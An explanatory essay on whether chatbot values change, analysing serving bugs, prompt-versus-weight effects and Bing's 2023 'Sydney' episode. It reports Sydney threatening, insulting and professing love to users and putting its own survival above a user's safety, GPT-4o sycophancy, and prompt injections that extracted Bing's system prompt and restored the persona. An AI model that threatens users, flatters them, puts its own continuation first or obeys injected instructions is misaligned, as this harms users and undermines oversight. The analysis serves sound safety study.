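# Did the chatbot's values change? Reading the public shifts in Bing, ChatGPT and Grok

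## How a deployed chatbot can change, and what would count as a change of values

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. Developers change these products often, and sometimes the result makes the news. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it flatter users for a time, and that July, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Each episode raises the question of whether the model's values had changed. There are also more mundane explanations. Somebody may have edited an instruction, the model may have slipped into a character, training may have rewarded behavior nobody intended, or a server may have been faulty.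 Choosing among these explanations requires knowing what a chatbot consists of and what would count as a change of values.

### The parts that produce an answer

The core of a chatbot is its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it, and conversations don't alter them. Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue, including novels, news reports, code and forum arguments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting such documents well requires some understanding of the people in them. To continue a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job they both want, the model has to represent what the man wants and what he might do about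 it.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a rating, and the training process adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts, and adding a new signal can weaken the influence of an old one even if nobody changes the old one directly. The weights contain no written instruction to flatter the user that an engineer could delete. To remove a disposition, the developer has to train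 the model again or carry out a rollback, which puts an earlier version back into service.

Everything else in the product is either input to the weights or software around them. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's words in every conversation. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the early example of OpenAI's system prompt, which from January 2023 began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI" and so gave the model a character to play. A chat template, which is a fixed pattern of markers, surrounds the prompt and the user's messages and separates one speaker's turn from the next.

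A system prompt can change without anyone editing it, because many services insert the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by varying only the date. Across nine models, accuracy on the worst and best dates of a year differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on school mathematics. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved by up to 4 points within one week. No date was reliably better than another, so the effect is noise, but it is large enough that a user comparing Tuesday's answers with Monday's could mistake it for a new model.

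The conversation so far is also an input. The software feeds the transcript back to the model at each turn, so a long exchange gives it many cues about how the next answer should sound. Some products also keep a memory, notes on a user that the software inserts into later conversations, so two people using the same model can get different treatment. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. A chatbot with a search tool also takes in web pages or social media posts written by strangers, and this text reaches the model in the same stream as its instructions.

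The last component is the serving software, which runs the model and turns its output into text. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks one of the likelier words at random. For Claude, it typically considers only words whose probabilities together reach 99 or 99.9 per cent, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The serving software also decides which machine handles a request and how long the model may reason before it answers. Sometimes it also decides which model replies. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin mention systems that switch between a standard model and a reasoning model within a single conversation.

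Of these parts, only the weights require training to change. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights have changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, without changing the name. By contrast, behaviour changed without retraining in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A new line in the system prompt, which capped the length of replies, lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. People who used the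 same models through the API, the interface for outside developers, were unaffected.

### A serving fault: Claude in August and September 2025

Faults in the serving software can be stranger than that. From early August 2025 users reported worse answers from Claude, and the reports contradicted one another. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs. One began on 5 August, when its software started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first about 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. A user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next, so one person could get poor answers from Claude while a colleague got good ones.

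Another bug, caused by a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to words that did not belong in the answer. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The remaining bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's software for Google's TPU chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned the wrong ones and omitted the best candidate. The failure depended on seemingly unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

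Anthropic fixed the bugs by correcting the routing and withdrawing code, without retraining the model, though someone who saw only the transcripts might have thought the model itself had changed. Two of the bugs never affected Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and the misrouting affected very few requests there (at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's). Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

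The damage also had no common theme. A broken shortcut for ranking words spoils answers about cooking and tax alike, and it is hard to see how it could produce consistent flattery or a consistent political line. Serving faults are therefore a plausible explanation when users say vaguely that a chatbot "got worse", but a weak one when its behaviour shows a recognisable pattern.

### What a value would be

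To judge from evidence whether a chatbot's values changed, we can define a value as a disposition, carried by the model's weights, to favour some conduct or outcomes consistently across prompts, topics and personas. A persona is the character a model enacts in a conversation, with its own tone, traits and apparent aims.

The requirement of breadth comes from the study of people. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose scheme of human values is widely used, writes that values "transcend specific actions and situations", which separates them from norms and attitudes. Someone who is honest only about money has a habit or a policy rather than a value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to machines and defines a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. Schwartz also ties values to feeling.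 The working definition leaves feeling out so that it can be used without knowing whether a language model feels anything, which transcripts and training records can't settle.

"Holds across" is a matter of degree. A disposition that persists under twenty unrelated system prompts is more likely to count as a value than one that persists under only two. It doesn't have to show in every response, because an explicit instruction can suppress a disposition without removing it, much as a talkative person can keep quiet in a library.

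On a rival view, only the persona a model enacts has values, so the weights are the wrong place to look for them. Marks and colleagues call it "fraught" to attribute beliefs, goals or values to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to the characters in a story the model writes, and they take the assistant that users talk to as roughly such a character. The model is like an author, whose own values readers don't infer from a villain's speeches. Some evidence from inside the networks also supports this view. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the ordinary assistant persona, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for composing a phishing email. When the model enacts an evil persona, the same signal is strong for phishing, so what looked like the model's own preference changes with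 the character.

If that is right, an episode like Sydney's has two possible explanations. Post-training may have altered the assistant character, in which case that character's values changed. Or a prompt or conversation may have led the model to play a different character, in which case the assistant's values stayed the same. The working definition separates these cases in nearly the same way, because the first requires new weights and the second does not. The two accounts differ over dispositions that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues, who are unsure how complete their account is, imagine a model trained to keep users engaged that learns to pick whichever persona a given user finds engaging. Even if no single persona had engagement as its goal, the product as a whole would still act to keep users engaged. Under the working definition that disposition is a value, which seems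 the better verdict, since it would shape conduct whichever persona was in use.

The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and that these belong to a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation, not to the model itself. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons, a model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any single description to fit. Taken strictly, his view implies that "ChatGPT's values changed in April" does not describe a change in any particular entity, since every new thread has a new one. Threads begun after the update could still tend to have different quasi-desires from threads begun before it, because of a difference in the weights or the inputs.

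A more radical view is that models have no values at all. Its empirical basis is the finding by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, that models' expressed preferences change with the format of the question and do not carry over from one issue to another. Casper concluded, in remarks to TechCrunch relayed by MIT News, that models are "imitators deep down". Philosophers can reach a similar view by a different argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them.

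The philosophical objection does not affect the working definition, because the definition does not require intentionality. The empirical objection could defeat it, because if every candidate disposition disappeared when someone reworded the question, no model would have values in this sense to change. The evidence so far is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the larger a model is, the better its choices fit a coherent scale of preferences, while Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that a new writing task changes the fine rankings but mostly preserves the broad ordering. If that pattern is general, a shift in something coarse, such as whether a chatbot threatens people, is a better candidate for a change of values than a shift in how it ranks two similar countries.

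### Which explanations compete

A change in a chatbot's behaviour can be both an artifact of training and a change of values, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. A reward artifact is a behaviour that the model learned because a reward signal favoured it, though the developer did not intend it. The term identifies a cause, while "changed values" describes a result, however it came about. Suppose a signal based on users' approval teaches a model to please people, and the model then does so on every topic, under every prompt and in every persona. That disposition is both a reward artifact and a new value. If the signal had only taught the model to end its answers with a compliment, the result would still be a reward artifact, but it would be a mannerism rather than a value. Showing that a reward signal caused a behaviour therefore does not show how widely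 the behaviour extends across topics, prompts and personas.

A prompt effect and a change of values are competing explanations for a shift in behavior. Calling the shift a prompt effect means claiming that the same weights would behave as before if given the old instructions, while calling it a change of values means claiming that they would not. Persona drift, a move away from the usual assistant persona during a conversation with no change to the weights, competes with a change of values in the same way, as do serving faults. The weights and the instructions can also change at once, in which case the question is how much of the shift each caused.

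Different explanations for a change in a chatbot's behavior make different predictions. Four checks can help tell them apart: changing the system prompt while keeping the weights fixed (a prompt swap), asking about unrelated topics, rolling back a change, and trying the same weights on another service.

| Explanation | Under a new system prompt | On unrelated topics | After a rollback | Same weights served elsewhere |
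|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | Persists, unless the prompt suppresses it | Appears there too | Ends when the old weights return; survives a return to the old prompt | Persists |
| Narrow reward artifact | Mostly persists | Stays close to the kind of answer that training rewarded | Ends when the old weights return | Persists |
| Prompt effect | Ends | Reaches as far as the instruction does | Ends when the old prompt returns | Absent, unless that service uses a similar prompt |
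| Persona drift | May weaken or recur; a fresh conversation usually ends it | Spreads within the conversation | Can recur after a return to the old prompt if the conversation invites it | Recurs in similar conversations |
| Serving fault | Persists, at random | Appears everywhere, without a theme | Ends when engineers repair the software | Absent, unless the fault is there too |

No single column decides a case. The prompt column is the easiest to misread, because a prompt can hide a disposition that it did not create. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI softened the flattery with a new system prompt before restoring the earlier model, but we can't infer from that patch's success whether the old prompt was at fault. It is more informative when the behaviour persists under a range of neutral prompts. Breadth of topic is ambiguous too. An instruction to play a villain will affect answers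 about gardening as readily as answers about war, so behaviour that appears across many topics is evidence of changed values only once the instruction has been removed. Rollbacks mislead when a developer reverses several changes together. Comparisons with other services require the same weights, which a shared product name does not guarantee.

### Dividing a shift between prompt and weights

When the weights and the prompt have both changed, arithmetic shows how much each contributed and when that question has no single answer. Let B(w,p) be the rate of some behaviour under weights w and system prompt p, with the conversation, the retrieved material and the serving software held constant. The old versions are w0 and p0, and the new ones are w1 and p1. The invented numbers below give the share of test conversations in which an imaginary chatbot praises a bad business plan.

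| Invented rates | Old prompt p0 | New prompt p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights w0 | 4% | 10% |
| New weights w1 | 16% | 40% |

The public sees the rate go from 4 to 40 per cent, a total shift of 36 points. It divides as follows:

- Prompt effect: B(w0,p1) − B(w0,p0) = 10 − 4 = 6 points.
- Weight effect: B(w1,p0) − B(w0,p0) = 16 − 4 = 12 points.
- Remainder: 36 − 6 − 12 = 18 points.

The remaining 18 points, half of the total, are the interaction, which appears only when the new weights are combined with the new prompt. Perhaps the new training made the model more likely to follow a line in the prompt about being encouraging. Neither the engineer who edited the prompt nor the team that trained the weights could have found this effect by testing their own change with the old version of the other.

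This makes a company's account of what went wrong hard to interpret. Rolling back only the weights lowers the rate from 40 to 10 per cent, and rolling back only the prompt lowers it from 40 to 16. Either step alone would seem to fix the problem, so a developer could truthfully report that reverting the weights removed 30 of the 36 points, or that reverting the prompt removed 24. The two figures add up to more than 36 because each includes the interaction between the two changes.

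The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. The new prompt multiplies the old rate by 2.5 and the new weights multiply it by 4. Since 4 per cent times 2.5 times 4 is 40 per cent, there is no interaction when the effects are multiplied. Someone who adds the effects can say that the two changes made each other worse, while someone who multiplies them can say that each had its usual effect, and both calculations are correct.

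Even a large weight effect is not enough to show a change of values, because the 12 points come from one prompt and one topic, and the definition requires a disposition that holds across many. To test for one, researchers could compare w1 with w0 again under a wide set of prompts, in several personas, and on topics far from business plans. If the gap persisted, that would be good evidence of changed values, but if it remained only for business plans, training would have changed something narrower. Zhang and colleagues add the model's reasoning before it answers as a factor, which B(w,p) holds constant, and the Claude Code episode shows that a developer can alter that as well.

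A real experiment fills three of the table's four cells. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how often eight small open models, asked about themselves, disclaim any inner life or real understanding with phrases like "I'm just an AI". The old weights were the models after pre-training only, the new weights were the same models after post-training, and the chat template, present or absent, stood in for the prompt. Without the template, the rate was 12 per cent for the old weights and 36 per cent for the new, a weight effect of 24 points. Adding the template to the new weights raised the rate to 53 per cent. Those further 17 points combine the template's own effect with its interaction with the weights, and the two cannot be separated because Maczan did not run the old weights with the template.

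The same models sometimes claimed the reverse, that they felt or wondered things. Such claims appeared in 5.5 per cent of answers from the old weights, 15 per cent from the new weights without the template, and 1 per cent from the new weights with it. Post-training made these claims nearly three times as common in plain text, but the template suppressed them. Comparing only the 5.5 and 1 per cent figures would wrongly suggest that post-training had made them rarer.

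## Bing's hostile "Sydney" persona, February 2023

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It included a chatbot that could search the web and discuss what it found. In its announcement, Microsoft described the underlying OpenAI model as "more powerful than ChatGPT" and customized for search, and promised that its own way of working with the model would bring "improved safety". Only a limited group of testers could use the chatbot at first. Within ten days, it had insulted and threatened several of them, and Microsoft had cut conversations to five turns.

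### From the launch to the five-turn limit

On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt through prompt injection, which means typing text that the model treats as an instruction overriding the developer's. The rules began "Sydney is the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search". They required the model to identify itself as Bing Search and not to disclose the name Sydney, an internal codename. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, repeated the attack and posted the rules on Twitter the next day. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February that the rules were genuine. Some observers had thought the leak was fake, because language models can easily make up text of this kind.

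Around that time, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", adding, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected this and other exchanges in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In another, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and that the film had not come out. When the user disagreed, it called them "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023), and told them, "You have not been a good user". The chatbot also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him.

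The best-known conversation lasted two hours. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the hidden, darker part of a personality, and invited it to imagine what might satisfy that self. It listed destructive fantasies, including making a deadly virus. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that it also told Roose that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It claimed that Roose was "not happily married". His account appeared on 16 February, the morning after Microsoft published its first explanation of the strange replies.

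The next day, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty transcript. Microsoft also changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. When users asked about its feelings or Sydney, it now gave some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Many users complained that the changes made the chatbot useless, and Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 turns per session.

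### Whether anything shifted

There is no record of an earlier version of Bing's chatbot that behaved differently, so its hostility in February 2023 cannot be called a change. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. Gupta said it became rude after being compared to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, a note on the thread, Willison (2023) found all the misbehaviour that came to light the following February, including the arguing and the gaslighting.

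*Fortune*, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. A copycat hoax is unlikely, though, because Sydney was not yet famous when the post appeared in November 2022. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

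Gupta may have been talking to an early form of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, though nobody has tied Gupta's exchange to that model. In February 2023, Microsoft had described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. On that description, the 2022 and 2023 chatbots could have had quite different weights. If unrelated weights had produced the same rudeness, the cause would probably be something else the chatbots shared, such as their instructions or the example conversations Microsoft trained them on. The possibility that both were GPT-4 removes most of the reason to blame the instructions alone.

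That leaves two things people might mean by a shift. One is the change within a conversation, as when the chatbot began politely and ended by declaring its love for a columnist. That change was real, but the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it can't have been a change of values in the sense used here. At most, the conversation brought out a disposition already in the weights. The other is the gap between what people expected and what they got. ChatGPT and Microsoft's announcement had led them to expect a polite assistant, but Bing's chatbot was a different product and fell short of that.

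It is also unclear how often the chatbot turned hostile. In the chatbot's first week, Microsoft had testers in 169 countries, and 71 per cent of their ratings of the AI answers were positive. Microsoft has not published a rate for threats or insults. The public record consists of screenshots that people chose to share because they were alarming. If one chat in 10,000 went wrong, a million chats would include about a hundred hostile ones. Hubinger could not be certain that all of his screenshots were real, though he thought their common quirks, such as heavy repetition, would be hard for a person to fake.

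### Long sessions and mirrored tone

Microsoft gave two causes in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also sometimes replied in the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft thought that the unintended style took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would never run into it.

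Parakhin wrote on Twitter that in long conversations, a problem with the tags marking each speaker's turn made the model mix up who had said what. It then continued the pattern of the conversation. If the transcript was an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument. Sometimes the model predicted the user's next message instead of answering.

This fits Roose's conversation well, since it ran for two hours and Roose kept asking for darker material. It also fits the many screenshots in which users were visibly trying to provoke a reaction. One commenter on Hubinger's post had used Bing for about a week for searches and friendly conversation, and had received only one clearly defensive reply. The commenter thought most of the published prompts would have upset a person too.

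However, some hostile replies came early and without provocation. Bing became defensive and suspicious after only about four interactions with another commenter, over an innocuous question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). That conversation wasn't long enough to confuse the model, and the user hadn't taken a rude tone that it could mirror. The *Avatar* quarrel began with a request for showtimes, and the user argued only because the chatbot had the year wrong. Parakhin's explanation that the model mixed up the speakers doesn't cover these cases either. A model that had lost track of the speakers should write things the user might have written, but "You have not been a good user" makes sense only as a message from the chatbot.

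The search tool explains von Hagen's case better than the length of the session does. The chatbot had retrieved his tweet about its secret rules, and the tweet became part of its input. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the reported exchanges by typing in the same prompts and failed every time, until he followed up on von Hagen's tweet. As the story spread, a search for Sydney would also have returned articles about its threats, giving the model a description of how Sydney behaves. But publicity can't have been necessary, because the behavior had already appeared in November 2022, before there was any.

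The turn limit was a poor test of Microsoft's explanation. Microsoft introduced it alongside the new instructions, and a spokesperson said the company had already updated the service several times (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). If threats became rarer after 17 February, any of these changes could have been responsible. The later limit of 30 turns, twice the length at which Microsoft said the trouble arose, might have been informative if nothing else had changed. But by 1 March Parakhin was saying that Bing's new chat modes used different prompts and differently trained models, so those longer chats did not test the same system as in February.

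### Hubinger's charge of misalignment

Hubinger was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further after pre-training. Its failures seemed to him either new or worse than ChatGPT's. He didn't know why, but he suggested what he called the "scary hypothesis" that Bing's chatbot ran on a larger pre-trained model, and that it is harder to train larger models not to act like agents with aims of their own.

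When commenters questioned the word "misaligned", Hubinger explained that he meant misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. By that standard the charge is hard to dispute, since no company wants its search engine to threaten customers. One commenter argued that Microsoft had more to fear from a false answer that someone relied on and sued over, but that is a dispute about which failure was worse. Hubinger's criterion also does not identify the cause. A careless system prompt could make a chatbot misaligned in his sense even if nothing in its weights favoured hostility, so one can accept the charge without believing that the model had hostile values.

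The commenters disagreed more deeply about whether the threats expressed any intent. One argued that they were a kind of hallucination, the usual term for a model's confident falsehoods. In this commenter's view, a model's statement that it is thinking about ways to kill you does not show that any process inside it is doing so, but output that actually served that end would be evidence of intent. Another commenter also doubted that there was intent, but answered that nobody had a principled way to tell hallucination from goal-directed planning, so it was too early to rule it out. A third thought the distinction might not matter much once models could act, because a system that has just written a threat will produce its next step as a continuation of that threat, whether or not it was playing a part.

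It was hard to test whether Bing's chatbot had a drive to harm people, because it could search and write but could not operate websites. One commenter proposed that a user tell the chatbot that reading a certain actor's name would put their life in danger, then bring up prompt injection, the subject that seemed to provoke it most, and see whether it used the name. Someone tried roughly this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot became annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, and it never gave the name. The evidence this gives against a drive to harm is slight, partly because there were so few trials and partly because the chatbot could end the conversation instead.

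A commenter in the same thread thought the chatbot's hostility was distinctive and consistent, and that it came mostly from the model and perhaps its system prompt, with users provoking the chatbot rather than programming it. The commenter claimed that the same prompts would produce nothing similar from ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. If so, the product had a disposition to retaliate when challenged, even if it was polite the rest of the time. But nobody ran the prompts systematically on all three chatbots, and a difference between products could still come from the system prompt or the search results. Outsiders couldn't test this by replacing Bing's instructions while keeping its weights fixed.

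The scary hypothesis now looks like a weak explanation of Sydney. The finished GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did not become known for threatening its users, so a larger pre-trained model can't have been enough on its own to cause Sydney's behaviour. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, took a calmer view than Hubinger at the time in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*. It wrote that the episode was a little evidence of how careful large companies would be, but that Bing was not very dangerous and was not an example of the most worrying kind of misaligned AI.

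### Missing training

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply the reward signal. Replying to Hubinger's post, a commenter guessed that Bing behaved differently because Microsoft had received an unfinished GPT-4 without this training and, in a hurry, had fine-tuned it only on sample dialogues.

The difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would matter most when a conversation goes wrong. Fine-tuning on sample dialogues teaches a model to imitate good conversations, which contain few examples of how to recover from a bad one. Once the chatbot has written something odd or hostile, the transcript no longer resembles the samples, so the model continues it the way it learned to continue such exchanges in pre-training. Its next message is likely to be worse. Reinforcement learning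 grades the model's own answers, so it can penalise the early mistakes and reward a return to politeness. On this view, long sessions mattered, as Microsoft believed, but only because the training had left the model with little ability to recover.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the February model had not had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led engineering for responsible AI at Microsoft, said that Microsoft and OpenAI had improved the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". She also said that a simulator had played a hostile user in thousands of conversations, which the model then helped to label as good or bad. She did not mention reinforcement learning. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 without further training, and had said that reducing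 "inaccurate or bizarre responses" would take time. When Parakhin described the new chat modes in March, he mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which the reply's author took as a sign that the February model had had no RLHF.

The evidence does not confirm the theory, though the author came to believe it did. Another participant in the thread pointed out that practitioners often use "fine-tuning" for any extra training, including reinforcement learning, so Bird's wording does not settle whether the model had RLHF. Parakhin's remark is compatible with an earlier model having had some RLHF. OpenAI's reported warning is the best evidence, and it suggests that OpenAI thought the model needed more training, but not which kind. Hubinger mentioned another possibility, that the training was misdirected rather than missing, because the developers had deliberately trained the model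 to play a different character from ChatGPT's and had chosen its personality badly.

### A story the model already knew

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, said his best guess was that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". An essay published by the AI Incident Database, which catalogues failures of AI systems, compared Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. Roose introduced the idea of a shadow self, and the chatbot elaborated on it. The hidden instructions had already given the chatbot a secret name and rules to keep confidential, which would suit a story about a machine with something to hide.

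The explanation fits Roose's conversation best, though incompletely, since nobody had asked the chatbot to fall in love. It fits the *Avatar* quarrel less well, because that exchange reads more like a bad-tempered argument on an internet forum than a story about a rogue AI. A model trained on web text has seen plenty of those arguments too, but if any kind of internet writing can count as the story, the explanation fits almost every reply and predicts very little. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which had learned from much the same sort of text, did not reply this way to people who asked about cinema listings. Missing or misdirected training could explain that difference, so the two accounts work better together. Later experiments on persona drift have measured how far a conversation alone can move a model out of its usual character.

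After Microsoft restricted Bing, a website called Bring Sydney Back used a hidden message to override the chatbot's instructions and bring back the Sydney persona. This shows that the new instructions had suppressed Sydney but that users could still bring it out. It is weak evidence that Bing's weights made the persona especially likely, because so much had been written about Sydney that a capable model could learn to imitate it from those accounts. By August 2024, a user had got Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, to imitate Sydney in a rant about Roose.

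### What Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed

Microsoft has explained the product's workings more fully than the model's training. According to its post *Building the New Bing*, published on 21 February 2023, OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft the previous summer. Microsoft combined the model with its search index in a system called Prometheus, which generated a series of internal searches for each question and gave the model the results to use in its answer. The post repeated that very long chats could lead to "a tone that we did not intend". When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it.

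The testing in India took much longer to become public. According to Madhyamam's summary of an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026, Microsoft ran the 2022 test against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review models before release. A Microsoft spokesman first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, and the company did not confirm that they had until after the investigation appeared. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". In a 2023 policy statement, Microsoft had listed GPT-4 among the models that the joint board reviewed. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India, but anyone reading the statement in 2023 would probably have assumed that the review came before any public use.

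After Roose's exchange with Sydney, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint from India, which had been on Microsoft's own forum for almost three months.

The facts that would decide between the explanations are not public. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said which snapshot of GPT-4 Bing used in February 2023, what post-training it had received, or whether that month's updates changed its weights as well as its instructions. Parakhin hinted that the real system prompt contained example conversations that the leaks left out, and Microsoft has not published them. Outsiders can no longer test the early model either. The last public way to reach it was reportedly Bing's Creative mode, and Microsoft removed the switch for that mode in August 2024.

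## Experiments on persona drift and what they imply about Sydney

Outsiders can't access Bing's early model, so they have to study other models to understand Sydney. Researchers have since measured how far conversation alone can move a chatbot from its usual character. They have also proposed an explanation of why a chatbot has a character at all, and Sydney was one of the first cases they applied it to.

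### From role play to the persona selection model

Three months after Bing's launch, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested thinking of chatbots as role players. If the text a model has to continue opens with a description of a polite assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. But the description is short, and each turn of the conversation adds to it or overrides it, so the role can change whether or not the user intends it to. The training text is full of other roles, including the familiar ones of the rejected lover and the machine that attacks people to protect itself, and Shanahan and colleagues thought a suitable prompt could bring out either. They gave the same explanation for why Bing's chatbot told von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most dialogue on the internet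 comes from people, who want to go on living, so a model that imitates this dialogue will write as if it wanted to as well.

A chatbot need not have a settled character when a conversation starts, unlike a human actor, who usually knows the part before the play begins. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then makes it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose an object at the start. They argue that a chatbot similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and that the range narrows as the conversation goes on. If that is right, a Sydney that turned nasty in the tenth turn had not been hiding its nastiness in the first.

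Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models fresh from pre-training, and they were unsure how well their account would hold after reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues extend it to finished products with their persona selection model. They credit the idea to Shanahan and colleagues, Andreas, and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, among others. In their version, pre-training teaches the model many characters and leaves it with implicit odds on what the "Assistant" in a dialogue is like, whether helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence about which character the Assistant is. When a developer trains the model to answer a question in a given way, characters who would have answered that way become more likely and the others less likely. This still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

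A quarrel with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that post-training leaves odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a polite character over a hostile one, and that each turn of the argument is three times as likely in a transcript where the hostile character is speaking. After n turns, the odds of hostility are 3ⁿ to 999. Politeness is still favoured after six turns, at 729 to 999, but hostility is favoured after seven, at 2,187 to 999. Multiplying the initial odds of politeness by a thousand would delay the reversal only until the thirteenth turn. A single input that strongly suggests the hostile character, such as a news story about Sydney's threats, could shift the odds as much as seven turns of argument.

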